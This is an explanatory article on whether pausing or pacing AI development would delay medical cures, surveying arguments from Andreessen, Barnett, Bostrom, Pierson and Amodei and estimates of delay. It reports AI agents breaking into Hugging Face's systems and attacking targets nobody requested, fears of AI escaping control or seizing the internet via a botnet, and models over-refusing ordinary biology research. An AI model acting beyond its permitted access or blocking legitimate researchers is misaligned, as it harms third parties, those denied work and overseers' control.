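# Restricting AI in research and the claim that it delays medical progress

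## The argument and the restrictions it is used against

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development of the most capable AI systems, and US President Donald Trump rejected the idea. Opponents of limits on AI argue, among other things, that AI will help to find cures, so slower AI means later cures, and some people will die who would otherwise have lived. This is the tradeoff argument, the claim that restricting AI means losing benefits, above all medical ones, that AI would have brought sooner.

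The argument is a chain of four links:

1. The limit slows AI that medicine uses.
2. That AI speeds research.
3. Faster research becomes earlier treatment.
4. The lives saved outweigh the harm prevented.

The argument fails if any one of its four links fails. A rule about AI in mathematics might not affect drug research. A chemist with a better model might still have to wait for cells to grow, and a laboratory that finds promising molecules twice as fast might only lengthen the queue for clinical trials. Delay might also cause fewer deaths than the limit prevents by averting a catastrophe. Even if the argument fails, the limit may still be pointless or harmful for other reasons.

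Most of the links can hold in part, and their fractions then multiply. In an invented example, a twelve-month halt in training new general-purpose models sets back the AI that drug researchers use by six months, because some of their tools come from elsewhere. Each month of that setback delays the research by a third of a month, because much of the work happens at the laboratory bench. If all the lost research time carries through to patients, they wait two months longer for the treatment. The pass-through, which is the share of a delay in AI that becomes a delay in treatments reaching patients, is then one sixth. Someone judging the halt has to weigh the harm it prevents against the deaths that the treatment would have averted in those two months.

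### What the different limits reach

Whether a limit on AI could delay medical progress depends first on which AI it slows. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A specialised model does one task or serves one field. The best-known example in biology is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Training it took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the frontier models of 2023. A limit on training frontier models could leave such systems unaffected. It could still slow biological research, though, because biologists also use frontier models to search the literature, analyse data and write software, including the software for new specialised models.

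It also matters whether a limit applies to training or to use. Training produces a model, which the company then runs for its customers. A ban on new training does not stop companies from running models they have already trained.

A pause is a halt to training AI models above some level of capability or computing power. Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. As usually proposed, neither affects models already in use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a pause in 2023 and explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting training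 or technical progress.

Under a pause or pacing, medicine keeps its current models but temporarily loses the improvement that the next ones would have brought. The size of the loss depends on the length of the delay, which differs widely between proposals. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international deal. An estimate of the lives lost under one of these proposals is therefore of little use for estimating the lives lost under the other.

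Other limits apply to AI use within a single discipline. A scholarly society or a journal might restrict how its members and contributors use AI, and mathematicians issued declarations about AI in their own field. Such rules affect the use of existing models, but only by the people who work under them. They could delay a medical treatment only through spillover, the effect that a limit or an advance in one field of research has on another.

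Safeguards against biological weapons affect medical research more directly. AI companies train their models to decline certain questions about dangerous pathogens, and they run filters that block some requests and answers. A vaccine researcher may ask for much the same information as someone with bad intentions, so a filter meant to stop misuse can also block the researcher. However, filtering a model already in use doesn't delay the next one, and companies can exempt laboratories they have vetted.

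Limits on data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI, often have little to do with the dangers of AI itself. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that many American communities were trying to block data centres, amid alarm over farmland, water and electricity bills. Refusing a building permit leaves existing models running but reduces the computing power available later for training and for serving customers, whether the work is for a hospital or an advertiser.

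Rules for AI in clinics can apply to products that doctors already use as well as to new ones. A regulator may require evidence that a program reads scans accurately before a hospital relies on it, or order the program's withdrawal. These rules do not restrict drug discovery, but the tradeoff argument applies to them most directly because the AI is itself part of the treatment. A rule that delays a program keeps patients from benefiting if the program works, but protects them if it does not.

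### From target to approved drug

Most of the argument concerns new drugs, which take a long time to reach patients. Researchers begin with a target, usually a protein, whose activity in the body they believe drives a disease. They then look for a molecule that changes what the target does, often by screening many thousands of compounds. Chemists alter the best candidates to make them stronger, more stable and less toxic. Researchers also test the compound in animals to learn how the body absorbs and clears it and what dose is harmful. This early work commonly takes four to six years, and most projects don't get past it.

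Human trials come next, in three phases. In a 2021 study of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry association, measured how long each stage lasted and how many drugs got through it.

| Stage | What it tests | Typical number of people | Average length | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Mainly safety and dose | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
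| Phase 2 | Signs of effect in patients | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Effect in large groups, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment | Several hundred to several thousand | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | Whether benefits justify risks | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

The stages add up to 10.5 years, and the percentages multiply to about 8%, the share of drugs entering Phase 1 that reach the market. Phase 2 is the hardest to pass because it is usually the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients.

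AI could change these figures in more than one way, and the tradeoff argument differs for each. A model that designs molecules quickly shortens the early years but leaves the trials as long as before. A model that picks better targets might save no time on any single drug but still bring patients more treatments, because fewer candidates would fail in Phase 2. Based on these averages, a limit that delayed the choice of a molecule in 2027 would mostly affect patients in the late 2030s.

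### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 dispute

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the first prominent call for a halt, an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). No leading company paused. US policy moved away from restriction after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In his first week he signed an executive order directing officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and that July the White House published an action plan that presented AI as a race for global dominance, as the Arms Control Association recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

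AI company employees published the next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after news that an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the number of signatories on the first day, and Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

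The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. This would make it possible to slow down, but they did not yet ask anyone to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text with an estimate of the share of staff who signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The shares are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn. Many senior people signed, but the signatories were a small minority of staff.

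Medicine was already part of the discussion. An OpenAI employee who signed as viemccoy reassured followers who favour fast development by describing themselves as "on the side of eliminating death and disease" and promising to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, objected to the statement's phrase "To realize AI's potential" because he thought it took for granted that AI was a good thing that needed a little extra care. He argued that AI's potential to destroy humanity was easier to realise than its potential to cure ageing. Mowshowitz thought this objection went in the right direction but was too harsh.

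In September the request for an option became a call to use it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that they supported a coordinated slowdown, as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. They also described the July statement as an endorsement of such a slowdown, which goes further than its text. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the other company heads. Each company could slow itself when necessary, Zuckerberg argued, without waiting for the industry to agree, a position that Avi Blizovsky (2026) set out in the Hebrew-language article *Should the AI Race Be Slowed?*

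Trump answered the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He conceded that the government could "put guardrails" on AI but said that critics were raising "things that won't happen". He also said that the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the company heads they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Two weeks later Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and ruled out working with China on AI (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

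The objection that an American slowdown would let China take the lead in AI is about national power, and it partly conflicts with the medical objection. If Chinese companies took the lead, frontier AI would keep advancing, and some of its medical benefits would still reach patients outside China, since drugs and published research cross borders. A slowdown that bound both countries would delay medical progress more, but it would not give China the lead. An opponent of limits can hold both objections, but it is harder to argue that the same proposal would cause both harms in full.

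The administration settled on a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies accepted outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards, and would still police themselves. The two governments also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, despite Trump's remarks about cooperation.

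In Congress, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted some safety measures but shared Trump's worry about China, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action to slow development. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. China promoted international cooperation and its own rules. It called the American companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic", as quoted by TechRadar in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

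At the end of November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to proposals for a law, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. He still called a pause ["infeasible and undesirable"](#) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Any such law would now be up to a different Congress, since Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

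## The case that slowing AI costs lives

Opponents of limits on AI were making the medical objection well before the dispute over pacing. The bluntest version is in Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, calls AI a universal problem solver and describes medicine as "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder".

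Someone may accept that slowing AI causes deaths and still deny that a legislator who votes to slow AI down kills anybody, since failing to bring about a cure is not obviously the same as taking a life. Andreessen supports the factual claim with a very general argument that smart people and smart societies do better on almost every measure, so more intelligence should mean fewer deaths, but he doesn't explain how a better model leads to a treatment.

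Andreessen does offer a precedent in the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He blames it on the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. The most persuasive part of his case, which this example points to, is that officials have a standing reason to err on the side of delay. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, its victims can be identified and can sue, but if a useful drug arrives two years late, nobody can say which of the dead it would have saved.

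A columnist in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. The Future of Life Institute had called that spring for a pause on general-purpose models, which scientists also use. On the lives AI might end, Andreessen only lists "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, among the ideas behind a long campaign to demoralise society.

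### Present tools and future AI

Some opponents of a pause point to AI that doctors and researchers already use or soon will. Others mean far stronger AI, which might cure diseases that nobody can treat now. The evidence for present tools is better, because hospitals and laboratories can measure what the tools do, but a halt in training would leave those tools in use. It would delay future AI, whose benefits are still a forecast. Andreessen mostly means future AI. He expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will carry human capabilities to "unimagined heights".

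The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) is about AI that was already in use or close to it. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, who worked at three different American think tanks, wrote it a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter. They had just served on an AI commission for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association. At the Cleveland Clinic, a large Ohio hospital, they had learned about AI for detecting strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. They wrote that pausing AI "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances".

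The claim is cautious, but one of its two examples doesn't fit the letter. A hospital could have kept using and improving a program that spots strokes during the six-month pause that the signatories wanted. New treatments are a better example, because researchers might have used the postponed models to look for them. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole also observed that many of AI's breakthroughs would take years to develop and adopt anyway, which they took to mean that existing laws could probably cope. Those years also make it less likely that delaying a model by six months would delay a treatment by as much.

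In August 2026 the argument was about an experiment in which Stanford researchers had made new viruses with the help of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had cited it as one reason for a pause when he wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Juan Londoño (2026) replied that the viruses were good news. They are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, and they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural bacteriophage. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that drugs no longer cure. Londoño wrote that a pause would stop such breakthroughs.

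That claim is too strong, because the Stanford team used existing AI, which a pause would leave available to them and to other laboratories. Patients might lose a better virus that a later model would have designed, but even that virus would have to get through human trials. Londoño's conclusion depends on what future tools could do, which his example of present tools doesn't show. He is right that Sanders had picked an experiment with obvious medical promise. But a laboratory that can design viruses to attack bacteria has also come some way towards designing viruses to attack people, which is presumably what alarmed Sanders.

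By September the argument was against pacing AI rather than pausing it. Sixteen days after Amodei's essay, TIME published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) by Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of Cognizant, a technology services company that helps other businesses use AI. Kumar does not oppose all AI policy. He favours a tax on AI use and thinks AI should amplify human labour, not eliminate it, according to TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026), published earlier that month.

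### Why general AI might matter more than medical AI

Neither Londoño nor the R Street commentators explain why medicine should need the most capable general models. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who co-founded a start-up that aims to automate work, has tried to. His main essay is *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), and he has extended it in replies to critics. His reasoning, which is entirely about future AI, comes to this:

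1. AI that can do most kinds of human work will come to drive most innovation, in medicine as elsewhere.
2. Delaying such AI therefore delays most medical progress.
3. Some people alive now will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived.
4. The delay would not reduce the risk of catastrophe by enough to make up for those deaths.

Many supporters of a pause say they favour technology in general, with AI as the single exception. Barnett thinks this position will become harder to hold as AI's share of economic growth rises. In simple growth models, AI that can replace human labour makes the economy grow ten or more times as fast. Most new technology would then come from AI, so stopping AI would be much like stopping technology itself. He compares it to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most of the others would come to depend on it.

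The comparison is imperfect, because businesses could spend the years of a pause finding new uses for existing models. For example, a critic told Barnett that models already had enough general intelligence for robots to do a good deal of manual work. Barnett answered that the best-known pause proposals would restrict the supply of AI chips. Training robots also takes chips, so a limit aimed at chatbots would make robots more expensive too. If Barnett is right, the first step of the tradeoff argument, that a limit slows the AI used in medicine, applies to more kinds of AI than the wording of a pause suggests.

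Another critic suggested speeding up AI systems for biology, such as AlphaFold, while slowing the general models that cause most of the worry. Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and could replace workers in many jobs. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed other industries that did not yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium. Someone also has to manufacture a treatment, transport it and give it to patients. He therefore doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease or reverse ageing.

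Barnett and Ege Erdil set out the economics behind this view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They start from the growth of output per hour worked in the United States, which has averaged about 1.9% a year since 1988. They estimate that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. They attribute around half to giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest to better management, practice and the spread of know-how. They argue that if most growth comes from sources other than research, AI will add more by doing ordinary work than by doing science.

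Barnett and Erdil then took 14 of medical scientists' tasks from an American survey of occupations and judged which of them an AI could do by abstract reasoning alone, such as writing or mathematics. Only six qualified, including just one of the five most important. The other eight included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. An AI able to do the whole job would need so many different skills that it could already do most other jobs too. Even then, Barnett and Erdil expect AI to speed up medicine mainly by automating work outside research, including building whatever experiments require.

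The growth figures are weaker evidence about health than about the economy. A cheap vaccine can save millions of lives and barely change output per hour, so research may matter far more to medicine than to growth. Barnett and Erdil also make clear that their sorting of tasks is guesswork, and AI agents have since become much better at long projects. Planning a study, which they classed as needing more than abstract reasoning, now looks easier to automate than preparing a tissue sample. The MRI example does show that a discovery can go unused for decades until the industries it needs exist, but not that every treatment is like that. Drug factories may already have nearly everything needed to make a new pill, and for pills a specialised model might do most of what a general one could.

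Barnett and Erdil expect AI to displace workers on a large scale before it brings dramatic medical progress, so their view does not support promises of cures soon. But the argument against slowing AI can hold even if the cures are far off. Suppose a treatment that could prevent a million deaths a year would have arrived in 2045, and a one-year pause in 2027 delays every later step by a year. The treatment would then arrive in 2046, and a million people it could have saved would die in the meantime, as many as if it had been due next year. If the pause delayed the treatment by less than a year, fewer would die.

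Barnett also does not think engineers can separate the useful part of general AI from the dangerous part. People worry about general agents because they could do so much, and he argues that they would speed up technology more than anything else for the same reason. In his words, "You can't eliminate the danger without making them less useful."

### People alive now and people who might live later

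Many of the people Barnett argues with are longtermists, who hold that the far future matters enormously because so many people could live then. Barnett says their usual case for delay draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity survives, it might spread through space and number vastly more people than have ever lived. Extinction would prevent all those lives, while slower technology would only postpone them. On this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction even slightly is worth a very long delay, however much the delay harms people alive today.

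Barnett's first objection is that giving significant weight to every possible future person makes the billions of people alive today negligible. He would reject such a view even if he thought AI was more dangerous. He also doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over such long periods. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do in twenty years, and nobody would accept a ruinous war because of its supposed benefits in a billion years.

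Barnett also questions whether AI threatens the far future the way an asteroid does. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still exist and might build a civilisation of their own. He calls such an outcome an absolute disaster for the eight billion people it would kill, but he doesn't think it would amount to the loss of the whole future.

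This last point depends on a civilisation of machines having value of its own. Critics reply that AI might not be conscious, or might care about nothing that people have reason to value. Barnett answers, fairly, that they cannot simply assume this, but he cannot assume the opposite either. His complaint about the rounding error is stronger because it needs no view about machine minds. However, it persuades only people who share his priorities, and it does not answer those who want a slowdown because they fear for people already alive.

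### A catastrophe would also kill the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström, then 58, wrote in a 2026 post that he worried the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill him before he reached 65. This objection still applies if we consider only existing people, since an AI catastrophe could kill all of them, including every patient waiting for a cure.

Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk of extinction being low. He would accept a short delay that greatly reduced that risk, but not a long one that reduced it slightly, and he doubts that delay would reduce it much. He expects AI to become safer the way aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia did, as people use it widely, see what goes wrong and fix it. In January 2026 he judged that existing models behaved ethically in the vast majority of conversations, and he saw no evidence that this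 was an elaborate deception.

Londoño took the July break-in at Hugging Face seriously, but he drew much the same lesson from it as Barnett would, that evaluators should study the failure and build better test environments. That is reasonable for failures people can recover from. Airlines learned from crashes because people were left to study them, but nobody would be left to study a catastrophe that killed everyone. The history of aviation is therefore little evidence of whether gradual correction would work against the risk Häggström has in mind.

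Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes his case without assuming that the risk is low. His earlier essay counted future generations, but here he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive within a few decades. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares it instead to surgery for severe heart disease. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually do so, and success would bring many more years of better health.

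The strength of Bostrom's comparison with surgery depends on how much AI could achieve. He assumes that it would cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe would then often be worth accepting. The acceptable risk falls if the gain in lifespan is smaller. The tools in use at the Cleveland Clinic are not evidence that AI will ever reverse ageing, so this version of the argument is as speculative as the catastrophe.

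A heart patient also chooses whether to risk his own life, whereas a company or government that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. People's interests in that decision differ. A woman of 85 may have no other chance of living much longer, while a man of 20 could wait thirty years for safer AI and still expect to benefit. Many people would also put their children's survival ahead of their own longevity.

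In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

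## The case for slowing AI even if cures come later

Other people hope for the same cures and would still rather wait for them. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, has more to lose by waiting than most because she carries a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She explained her position in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in June 2026, when she was 35. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. One in four women with her mutation develops breast cancer by age 40, and her mother, who also carries it, was diagnosed at 45.

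Fifteen years before, Pierson had met Dario Amodei. Both wanted to use AI to detect cancer, and he helped her enter the field. In 2024 Amodei wrote that superhuman AI might cut cancer deaths by 95%, but Pierson now finds herself hoping it will be delayed.

She takes this view partly because she doubts the cure will come soon. AI does best where it can practise without limit and see exactly what happens, as in chess and much of mathematics and coding. Cancer data come from slow experiments and trials, and nobody may experiment freely on patients. Most of the AI experts in a survey that Pierson advised on also expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

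Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, so she would give up less by delaying it, which makes her choice easier than her title suggests. But she still thinks delay would mean losing something. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and she would cheer for stronger models if curing cancer were all they did. She worries about everything else they do and how little time anyone has to prepare for it.

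Pierson's example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June. Anthropic feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons, so at first the company stopped it from answering most basic questions about biology. Pierson points out that this made it much less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

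Opponents of limits could cite the same case, because a restriction took the model away from cancer researchers. But Anthropic called the block on biology temporary, and with more time before the release it might have built a filter that did not block those researchers. In this case, at least, releasing the model quickly did not give medical researchers a better tool sooner.

Pierson's willingness to accept the risk of cancer for herself shows that she is sincere, but it cannot settle what risks other people should have to accept. A slowdown would also affect patients who would choose differently, including some who are already dying. The reasoning in Andreessen's manifesto implies that she is wishing for their deaths. Bostrom's comparison with surgery has a similar problem, because a surgical patient consents to the risk, while pressing ahead with AI would also endanger people who would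 refuse it.

Pierson doubts that AI will bring the cure, which makes delay seem less harmful. The journalist Kelsey Piper did not rely on that doubt in *The costs of caution* (2023). She argued that anyone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should think it could come within years of AI that can do researchers' work. Slowing such AI would then lead to a great many deaths, but Piper still favoured caution.

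### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei also expects a great deal from AI, and opened his September essay by saying that it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay would harm people whose diseases were about to become curable. His own father died of hepatitis C at a time when treatment cured about 40% of patients, and within a few years a new drug had raised that figure to 95%. Long Yue's Chinese-language article *Anthropic CEO on Slowing AI Development* reports that Amodei told this story to CBS, the American broadcaster, on the weekend his essay appeared.

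In January 2026, Amodei thought that slowing AI substantially was not a real option. He believed that AI posed an existential risk, but that if the democracies slowed down, the autocracies would carry on. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, a French translation and commentary, Puel (2026) describes the September essay as a reversal of that view.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which the July signatories had also warned about. He wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The break-in did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved just as badly could take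 over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying the dangers of AI on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

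Amodei says researchers have methods for looking inside a model, which he compares to brain scans, but still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens there. He thinks a focused effort could improve their understanding a great deal in one to two years, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026).

Amodei partly agrees with Barnett that people make AI safer by learning from capable systems. They disagree about whether that learning can keep up while each model helps build a stronger one. Amodei's evidence that it cannot is recent, and much of it comes from inside AI companies.

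He takes the lost benefits seriously. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of them or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In the CBS interview he rejected a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. He could not accept a complete ban because the medical breakthroughs would never come. He does accept smaller losses. Biology students complain that Claude refuses to help them, and he said he would rather be mocked for this than wake up to find that someone had used Claude to kill.

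### How much delay the proposals would cause

Amodei's November essay made a more specific proposal for slowing AI. It called for a law with five elements, which Lotz (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. Under the law, the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

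Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. The wait would not by itself stop the company from offering the new model to a hospital or drug developer immediately. It would set medicine back only by delaying later models.

Anthropic said it would adopt a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the difference from the recommended 60 to 90 days to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to work on alignment and secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

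Lifland estimates how long the waiting periods would delay the automation of AI research and of office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long they would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
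|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, because both come from the forecasting model of Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland also warns that the figures are very uncertain. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already cleared for use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

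Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland calculated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Delays this short would do patients little harm. If only a sixth of a delay in AI reached them, as in the invented example of a twelve-month halt, 126 days without AI progress would hold up treatments by three weeks. A three-week wait for an important treatment can still mean many deaths, but far fewer than a halt of several years would cause.

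A short delay also adds little safety. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström had compared the September proposal to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

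Häggström's comparison may undervalue a well-timed delay. If a new model has a hidden fault, two months of testing could reveal it before the model is used to develop its successor. That would be worth more than the same delay spread evenly over several years. This benefit depends on whether the tests can find such faults and whether anyone then holds the model back.

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, suggests that slower AI may even turn out to be faster. A serious accident, for example, might lead governments to shut models down for much longer than any waiting period, and the fate of Fable 5 shows how abruptly a model can disappear. If pacing prevented such a shutdown, patients could get treatments sooner. But nobody can say how likely that is, so it is a weak basis for denying that pacing has a downside.

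### Late cures and irreversible disasters

People who would accept later cures would rather risk slowing AI unnecessarily than risk a disaster from which nobody can recover. Suppose the world slows AI down and the danger turns out to have been small. A cure that could have come in 2035 comes in 2036, and everyone who falls ill after that can still have it. But if the world does not slow down, the danger turns out to have been real, and AI kills everyone or takes control for good, nobody gets the cure or a second chance.

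The obvious reply is that a death caused by delay is as permanent as a death caused by AI. People who die in 2035 cannot benefit from a cure that comes later. Amodei's father, for example, died before the cure for hepatitis C arrived.

So the argument cannot rest on permanence alone. The catastrophe must also be much larger, as extinction would be. Even then, a slowdown must reduce the chance of extinction enough to make up for the deaths it causes. Break-even calculations can estimate the reduction required, but the result depends on whose lives one counts.

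The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. It applies fully only to extinction or a permanent loss of control, which people could not reverse, and these are the outcomes with the least evidence. The botnet that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage, but people could rebuild afterwards. A pandemic from an engineered virus might kill millions and still leave survivors able to change course. In those two cases, the harm that slowing AI would prevent has to be weighed against the deaths from delayed cures, and both are finite.

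A slowdown must also end if the cures are to come later rather than never. Andreessen's example of nuclear power illustrates this risk. A 60-day wait ends on a known date, although the agency in charge could lengthen it. Lifland wants to prevent the most dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and nobody can put a date on that. If they never learned how, any cures that depended on such AI would never come either. Lifland could answer that building it without that knowledge would be worse, but he could no longer say that the benefits had only been postponed.

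### Rivals who do not slow down

If one developer slows down and the others do not, the danger remains. Amodei himself raised this objection in January, and his two reasons for changing his mind, faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, do not resolve it. They make a slowdown more desirable, but they do not make China or a competitor in California more likely to join one.

Amodei answers with the rest of his plan, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Vonk says this would require a government waiver from antitrust law, which normally bars such agreements between competitors. The United States would also seek an agreement with China, which could range from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Amodei thinks the strongest version is unlikely.

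If China does not slow down too, the size of the American lead limits how long the United States can slow down. A country that is a year ahead can use some of that year for safety work and stay ahead. In his November essay, Amodei argued that the lead was large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States had other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses this view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also wants to keep the controls on exports to China. Lifland replies that the lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks safety needs.

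A slowdown that rivals ignored would delay cures less than one they joined, but it would also prevent little harm from AI, and it might make matters worse if it let a less careful developer take the lead. Supporters therefore have to defend the longer delay to cures that an effective slowdown would cause.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

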